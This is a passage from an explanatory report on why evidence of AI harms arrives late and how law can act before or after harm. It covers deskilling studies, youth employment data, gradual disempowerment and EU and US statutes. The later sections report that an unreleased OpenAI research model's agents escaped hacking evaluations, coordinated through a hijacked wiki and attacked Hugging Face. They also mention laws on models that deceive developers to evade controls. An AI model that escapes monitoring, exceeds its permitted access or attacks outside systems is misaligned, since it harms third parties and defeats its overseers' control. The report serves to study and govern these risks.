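| 10.5% | 57,600 |

The study can find the effect only after it has happened. By then, about 144 of the 14,400 users have become lonely who otherwise would not have, and the researcher has studied only a tiny fraction of all users. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If loneliness among them rose by one percentage point, seven million more people would be lonely, but a study of a few thousand would probably miss the increase. Even with a larger sample, researchers would have to wait two years to see the effect if the loneliness takes that long to develop.

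A large sample also reduces only random error. If lonely people are more likely to start using chatbots, users would be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

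*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors did without an AI tool once they were used to working with it. The study covered four Polish centres in a randomised trial. They introduced the tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021, after which it switched on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to learn to use it.

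Before the introduction, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten their skills in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off. The doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so if the fall is real, regular practice did not prevent it. That counts against the idea that people can stay good at overseeing machines by doing some of the work themselves.

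However, other things also changed that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues corrected for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

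The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without help before the tool arrived. If AI helps at all, the drop could mean that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become so inattentive that the tool could not make up for it. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

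The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the best rates, and a centre often does worse after an unusually good three months anyway. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a drop that could be chance. Subgroups this small are unreliable, but if working with AI generally makes doctors less attentive, the result should not depend so heavily on five of them.

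Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The later review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and listed seasonal variation among other possible explanations.

A later Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) of at least 5 millimetres.

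| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish ones were still switching between days with it and days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Since hospitals buy these tools to keep using them, doctors could still do worse on days when the tool fails.

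The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it looks. The tool didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The trial's margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall of about five points among them, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

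A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI held steady. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

The study's last Polish examination took place in March 2022, but its results did not appear until August 2025. In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether the effect exists. They could measure it with the detection rate, a simple number that hospitals already collect. Disagreements about effects without such a number will probably take longer to settle.

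### Young workers and the 19 percent gap

Studies of employment have far more data, but their conclusions differ even more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

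Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses in the economy. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

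Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 percent, so the 19 percent gap does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job to AI. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may come from young people who would otherwise have entered the more exposed ones. A graduate who becomes an electrician because software companies aren't hiring widens the gap twice, as one fewer worker in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one.

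Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed and correcting for other differences between them.

| Correction | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
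| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this comparison, but correcting for education halves it, and after all three corrections the remaining gap could be due to chance. The correction for education may not be right, though. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so it may be hurting graduates' jobs. If so, the correction removes part of the effect it was supposed to isolate. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, the correction is needed.

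The gap is also much smaller in the government's household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, a gap small enough that it could be chance. The payroll data come from ADP, whose customers tend to be larger firms. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that these occupations have fallen 30 points from their 2020 peak relative to the least exposed, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

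### Remote work as the rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work is a better explanation. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has reason to prefer experienced people. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

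AI and remote work seemed about equally important when considered separately. In occupations with high exposure to either one, the share of junior people among new hires had fallen by around five percentage points by 2025. In a calculation that included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also favours remote work as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. But it also suggests that remote work prepared the way for AI by breaking office jobs into pieces that a machine could handle. If so, part of the decline needed both causes, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between them.

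Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in August. The gap they had found barely shrank when they corrected for remote work, even with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could on payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the data sources probably explain the difference, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles. The two teams also define a junior worker differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

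Both teams have millions of records but can't settle the question, because occupations exposed to one cause, AI, also tend to be exposed to the other, remote work. Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two kinds of exposure. The useful evidence comes from the few occupations that don't fit this pattern. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while many lawyers and therapists can work from home and are less exposed to AI. The payroll comparison covers 608 occupations for the youngest workers, and adding more workers to each would not create more exceptions.

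Other evidence points in both directions:

- Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask, who found no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI.
- Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not to blame because unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. This is fairly weak evidence, since some exposed jobs, such as customer service, often don't require a degree.
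- NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 American firms. At those that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. Firms that are already growing may also be the ones that can afford AI, so the growth need not be a result of it.
- SIEPR (2026), a Stanford institute for economic policy, notes that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

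The disagreement affects what people should do. Lambert and Schindler see their result as a cause for optimism, because employers can improve how they train remote workers, whereas replacement by AI would call for more drastic policies. But a government can act before the economists agree, because helping employers train beginners would be useful under either explanation. Similarly, the Chicago exchange could pause trading in 2010 without knowing who had started the fall.

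### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Fewer jobs for beginners might be an early sign of a larger change. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI rebelling and without anyone intending it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. Votes and laws matter too, but people can defend them partly because they can strike, refuse to cooperate or take their work elsewhere.
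2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles. An institution that declines to use it falls behind its competitors.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to respond to them. A strike is no threat to a company that has no workers.
4. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence governments, governments that depend on taxes from those companies will protect them, and AI-made culture can make the new arrangement seem normal.
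5. Eventually people may no longer be able to reverse the process, even if most of them want to.

Each step can look sensible when somebody takes it. A tax office that automates its work saves money, and nobody could identify that decision as the moment when people lost control. The special danger is that the process gradually reduces people's ability to act, so they might notice and understand the problem but still respond too late.

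Countries that depend on oil offer a partial comparison. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and political scientists have long argued that such governments tend to be less accountable. But Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that are already strong when the oil money arrives may be able to withstand its effects.

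Another difficulty for the argument is that societies look after children and pensioners, who do little paid work. One possible explanation is that workers care about their own parents and children and have the bargaining power to protect them. If nobody's work were needed, that protection might weaken. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and it is hard to say how much of their influence depends on other people's work.

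A more serious objection is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, companies and governments will still serve some people, so power will probably pass to a small group. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it is a more familiar problem, and laws on taxation, ownership and competition deal with it directly. People with loyal and capable AI advisers might also notice the danger early and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an owner who holds a company back for the sake of human interests may lose to one who doesn't, so even the owners might have little real choice. The main dispute seems to be whether competition between institutions would be that fierce, and whether governments could restrain it.

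The argument also assumes that AI will replace people across most of the economy, which the payroll data do not show so far. In occupations where AI mainly complements workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment, especially among experienced people. Institutions that use AI this way still need their staff. Some researchers also expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt.

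The argument predicts no single dramatic event, so a year without one is not evidence against it. To test it, researchers would have to measure both how much institutions need people and how much those institutions respond to people. They could measure need by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Responsiveness is harder to measure. Researchers could check whether government policy follows public opinion less closely in areas where AI has replaced more people, but policy has many causes, and the comparison would have the same difficulties as the employment studies.

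### How people could see such effects sooner

A *staged rollout* gives a new system to some people first and to others later, so the second group shows what would have happened without it. The Polish trial, for example, switched the AI on and off by date. This created two similar groups of patients, which is a good way to measure how much the tool helps on the day it is used.

Comparing days with AI to days without it was a poor way to find out what the tool did to the doctors, because the same doctors worked on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could also distort other trials. If doctors get worse without AI because they are used to having it, the comparison will make the tool look better than it is. To measure the effect on doctors, a health service would have to introduce AI at some hospitals several months before others. If two of the four Polish centres had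 waited until spring, their results would have shown the effect of the suspended screening programme by itself. A convincing trial would need more than four centres.

AI companies could easily measure effects on individual users. A company with hundreds of millions of users could keep 14,400 of them on an older version for a year and compare them with 14,400 on the new one. It would have to ask about their lives or test their skills, since satisfaction with the product is a poor measure of these effects, as the GPT-4o update showed. The method works less well for effects on jobs. If companies that use AI stop hiring beginners, those beginners apply to companies that don't, so the comparison group is affected too. Researchers would have to compare whole regions instead, and few governments could keep AI out of a region for long.

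Researchers also need a *baseline*, a measurement from before people adopted the technology, and they can't collect one once almost everybody uses it. Pedersen and colleagues had a baseline because each doctor first worked without AI and Norway already kept a national register of colonoscopies. In the payroll records, a sample going back to 2018 showed that exposed occupations had boomed and begun to decline before ChatGPT. Researchers who started measuring in November 2022 would have missed this.

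Finally, researchers need to know who uses AI and for what. Most employment studies only estimate which occupations could use it. The Anthropic Economic Index shows which tasks people bring to Anthropic's model Claude and whether they have Claude do the work or help them with it. Using these data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had declined in occupations where Claude mostly did the work, but not where it mostly helped. They consider how this pattern varies with age to be their most direct evidence about the mechanism, and remote work alone would not obviously produce it.

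The index covers one company's users, though, and Claude itself sorts the conversations into the two types. It also doesn't link employers' use of AI to their hiring. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* therefore calls for much more detailed data on AI use at work, to separate its effects from those of remote work. AI companies hold part of this information and employers hold the rest, and neither has much reason to publish findings that might embarrass them.

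Some of the delay is shrinking. The Stanford team first documented the employment gap in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, but its public dashboard now updates the main figures every month. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Brynjolfsson says the purpose is that "society can shape this transformation, not merely react to it." Monthly figures help people notice a change much more than they help explain it. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

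Governments therefore have to decide how much evidence to wait for. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN's scientific panel on AI (2026) warned in July that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it.

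## Laws that act before harm and laws that act after it

A government that waits for clear evidence of harm from AI may find the technology hard to change by then. The British researcher David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

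*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Later the effects were obvious, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

### Decisions that people can afford to get wrong

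Many writers cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's proposed response. He thought it hopeless to forecast the effects of a new technology, so he looked for decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if it does little damage before they fix it. He considered choosing such decisions equivalent to choosing systems that respond quickly to steering, and to keeping other options open.

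He distrusted technologies that had long lead times, came in very large units, and needed heavy investment and special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes. When nobody knew what a remedy would cost, he advised choosing the option with the lowest fixed costs, because people would lose less if they had to abandon it.

Some decisions about AI are easier to correct than others. OpenAI could restore the older GPT-4o in 2025 because it had kept that version and ran the model on its own computers. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take back the copies people have downloaded. A hospital that stops training radiologists because it has an AI tool can start again, but it will wait years for the first new radiologists.

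Collingridge also described how planners can make their own forecasts come true. If they expect demand for electricity to grow, they build extra power stations. Consumers then use more electricity because supply is plentiful, so the forecast looks right and the planners never give saving energy a fair trial. Companies that build data centres for the AI use they expect could make their forecasts come true in the same way.

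Correctable options usually cost more, as Collingridge admitted. Suppose that a correctable system costs €10 million more than a rigid one that does the same job. If the choice proves mistaken, the loss is €200 million with the rigid system and €20 million with the correctable one. If *p* is the chance of a mistake, the correctable system is worth its price when

*p* × (200 − 20) > 10,

which means when *p* is above about 5.6 percent.

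Croy objects that such a calculation needs knowledge that Collingridge says people can't have. Someone in 1908 who couldn't foresee smog couldn't have estimated the damage it would do or the cost of monitoring the air. Even if mistakes are certain to happen, they may be too small to justify the expense. Every decision also closes some options and opens others, so keeping options open helps only if people can tell which ones they will want.

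Croy is right that people can't do without forecasts, but they often need only a rough one. In the example, they have to judge whether the chance of a mistake is above or below 5.6 percent, and they can do that without knowing what the mistake will be. Croy reaches a similar position. He points out that people could predict the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than those of the car in 1908, and he recommends that developers always pursue some correctable options.

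Collingridge wanted the groups with a stake in a technology to share power over it, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he didn't explain how to decide who is affected or how weak groups would make themselves heard. When hundreds of millions of people use a technology, giving every affected group a veto would probably mean that nothing happened.

### Slow laws

Laws are also slow to make and correct. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. People now call this the *pacing problem*.

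The European Union's AI Act shows how long a law can take to come into effect. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Commission's powers over makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow more than 500-fold in that time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that lawmakers wrote the Act before companies had developed and widely deployed AI agents.

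That growth factor overstates the difficulty, because a legislature doesn't have to write a new law for every model. A duty to report serious accidents can apply to systems nobody had imagined when the law passed, while rules that describe a technology in detail go out of date much faster.

The pacing problem can also be an excuse for having no rules. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) write in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that steam-age industrialists argued innovation was too fast for regulation, and that deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

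The danger in Collingridge's dilemma is that a harmful technology can become entrenched. The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues adds the danger that bad rules can become entrenched too. Together, the two dilemmas are a reason to pass laws early and make them easy to correct.

A legislature could give a rule an expiry date or let a regulator update its technical definitions. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, though the legislature still has to pass them. But companies can't plan as well if the rules may change each year, and lobbyists get another chance to influence them each time.

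### What each legal tool needs to know

Governments can act on AI before harm through licences, required tests and *capability thresholds*, which trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. After harm, they can use liability, incident reports, investigations and recalls.

| Tool | Information it needs | How fast it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Evidence from the company that its product is safe enough | Blocks use from the start, but approval can take months or years | Regulators lack expertise, or the danger arises before anyone needs a licence |
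| Required test | A known danger and a way to measure it | Days to months before release | The system behaves differently in use, or nobody thought of the danger |
| Capability threshold | A measurable ability that comes before the harm | Almost at once after the measurement | The measurement is poor, or the safeguards are too weak |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, and how much harm there was | Years, though fear of a lawsuit works earlier | Victims can't prove the cause, or the company can't pay |
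| Incident report | That an incident has happened | Hours to weeks after discovery | Nobody notices, or the legal definition leaves the incident out |
| Investigation | Records, and access to the people and systems involved | Months | Records are missing, or the company has already replaced the system |
| Recall | Which versions are faulty and who has them | Hours to months | Copies are out of reach, or users can't do without the product |

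Required tests suit products that behave much the same everywhere, and AI agents may not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine. A later version of the system, with better tools and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. A regulator who had tested that version only there would have passed it, but it then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

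Capability thresholds can save time because people decide in advance what they will do. OpenAI used one of its own thresholds when it restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

A legal threshold has to be something outsiders can check, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, above 10^25. Computation is much easier to measure than dangerous ability, but the link between the two weakens over time. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. After two years, a developer could match a model at California's threshold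 with a ninth of the computation, and so escape the law. Shortly afterwards, the computation needed would fall below the EU threshold too.

Liability has the great advantage that lawmakers needn't foresee the harm. The company, which knows most about its system, decides which precautions are worth taking. But the incentive can be far too weak. Suppose that an accident would do €10 billion of damage, that victims would win their case 30 percent of the time, and that the company could pay at most €2 billion. It can then expect to pay

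30% × €2 billion = €0.6 billion

per accident, which is 6 percent of the damage. Insurance that the law makes compulsory would raise the amount it could pay, but it wouldn't help victims prove the cause.

Lawsuits are also slow. Torreggiani and colleagues note that juries returned landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube over harm to young people only in 2026. The trials brought out internal documents indicating that social media companies had known of the damage. Lawmakers can use this evidence when they write the next law, but many of the young people harmed have already grown up.

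### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule it and stop it.

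This duty is not yet in force. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents won't count as high-risk, and that a duty of human oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, to assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. To enforce this, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales and order it to restrict or recall a model. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information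 on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began.

In the United States, the states have gone furthest in regulating advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law, which lost provisions on safety and liability before it passed.

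New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). These are the deadlines for reporting incidents in the EU, California and New York:

| Rule | Start | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, and 5 days for a serious security breach |
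| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | With the high-risk rules, from 2 December 2027 | At most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened |

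### Whether these laws reach an internal research model

Most of these laws would have been hard to apply to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack in July, because it was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released.

In the EU, it is disputed whether the AI Act applies to a model before a company places it on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI had not yet placed its model there. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

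If the courts accept this, the law would apply only after an escape, so the Commission could punish one but would have little basis for demanding precautions against it. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a possible way around this from Bloomberg's sources, who say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. That would give companies a reason to take precautions earlier, but OpenAI and Anthropic could well challenge it.

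In October, the Commission asked both companies about the incidents. Newsit reports that the Commission has so far only requested information and is reviewing the answers, but may open formal investigations in December or January. By December, about five months will have passed since the attack, long enough for anything that doubles every four months to grow 2.4-fold.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, now calls this a mistake. The law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody.

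SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could argue that 700 agents breaking into a company show such a risk, and OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to score points in a test.

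New York's law had not taken effect in July. Because it follows California's closely, the same definition would probably have limited it too. Illinois's audits might have helped more, but only if they covered the testing of unreleased models. An auditor who asked which runs OpenAI did not monitor could have found the hacking evaluations before the agents escaped from them. With annual audits, though, a new gap in monitoring would stay open for six months on average.

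The reporting deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack on 20 July and published a statement the next day, sooner than the EU's code, California or New York would have required. Anthropic told its victims within four days of finding the first suspicious runs. Commission officials say both companies told them before going public (TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*).

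OpenAI had already lost weeks between seeing the first signs and understanding them. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't shorten that delay, and it may discourage the company from looking closely. When staff traced an alert to the agents' message board on 27 June, the attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened yet. There would have been no reportable incident under California's definition, so a regulator would have struggled to argue that the deadline began that day.

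Outsiders discovered another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but would not say when, so the public can't tell whether the report arrived "without undue delay".

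OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. It asks the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would improve the law more than a shorter deadline would, because monitoring can help developers notice a problem sooner. But the proposed wording describes the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, so it may not cover a different kind of incident, such as manipulation of a company's own staff.

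In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Biology offers a precedent for regulating research before it produces anything to sell. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how scientists paused early experiments that combined genes from different organisms in the 1970s, assessed the danger and resumed with stricter laboratory rules. The American government later paused funding for work that could make deadly flu viruses spread between mammals, while experts studied the risks. Governments had strong influence over this research because they paid for much of it. AI companies mostly pay for their own research, so governments would need a law to restrict it.

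KTVU reports that in September the sponsors of the three state laws, Wiener and his colleagues from New York and Illinois, wrote that progress in AI would probably outpace government action and asked the companies to agree on a pace among themselves.

### The case for learning from failures

Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Britain grounded the fleet, and engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank, then raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore. The test revealed a weakness that the designers had missed, and manufacturers elsewhere used the result. Today investigators also study small failures that hurt nobody, which gives them far more cases to learn from than crashes alone.

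*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives aviation and nuclear power as examples of technologies that people manage well even though they can't calculate all the dangers. In both industries, a fairly small number of competent organisations run standardised systems with several layers of protection, and hardly anybody objects in principle to strict safety rules. Aviation regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, which keeps crashes rare enough to study one at a time.

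In medicine, people have learned from failures, but only after others were harmed. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957 and withdrew it in late 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies around the world. Governments responded with much stricter rules on testing medicines, which have protected people ever since.

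In the United States, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide needed approval first. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, so the drug never went on general sale there. She had not predicted the birth defects. A licensing requirement can therefore prevent a harm that nobody has foreseen, because the regulator can block a product that the company hasn't shown to be safe, without having to show that it is dangerous. This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, but it also delays all the good medicines that need approval.

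The best-known case for relying mainly on adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. The spread is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines around electric motors, which took decades. Safety rules and the need for reliability slow adoption further in dangerous uses.

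If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will see many small failures before it depends on AI for anything vital, and will have time to respond to them. They argue that strict limits on who may build advanced models would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less prepared, so they prefer *resilience*, the ability to limit damage from any source and recover from it.

Their account fits the employment data fairly well, since researchers have found no widespread job losses, but it fits the speed of adoption less well. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that counting users is misleading, because the count includes people who haven't reorganised anything, such as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week.

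The July attack is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The research model had no customers, so slow adoption protected nobody. Criminals also don't have to satisfy a safety regulator before they adopt a new tool. However, Hugging Face's own staff noticed the intruders and removed them without knowing what they were, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The two sides may agree more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan was a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, and Kapoor was in its writing group. The two sides seem to disagree less about whether evidence comes late than about how much damage AI could do before it arrives.

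### When waiting for failures does not work

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it, notice it, can explain it, and have enough time before the next one. Some harms from AI may not meet these conditions.

A harm may happen too fast for the law to stop it once it has begun. The police can't investigate a seven-minute takeover of a school's network while it is happening, and a court case years later won't help the pupils whose data the attacker copied. The law can still require precautions beforehand, such as automatic limits on what an AI agent is allowed to access. It can also require companies to share warnings quickly, which helps later victims even if it is too late for the first.

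A harm may also be irreversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how regulation of pollution has usually lagged behind industry and then caught up, but it counts this as a success only where the environment doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime. A recall can't bring back a published model that criminals have already downloaded. If such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, a single failure might kill more people than the lesson from it could save. A licence or a required test before publication makes much more sense for that model than for a chatbot that recommends bad restaurants.

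Some harms are hard to trace to a cause. A young person who can't find a first job has no one to sue if economists can't agree whether AI or remote work is responsible. Incident reporting doesn't help either, because there is no single event to report. A subsidy for training beginners would help under either explanation, and it is easy to reverse, so it passes Collingridge's test.

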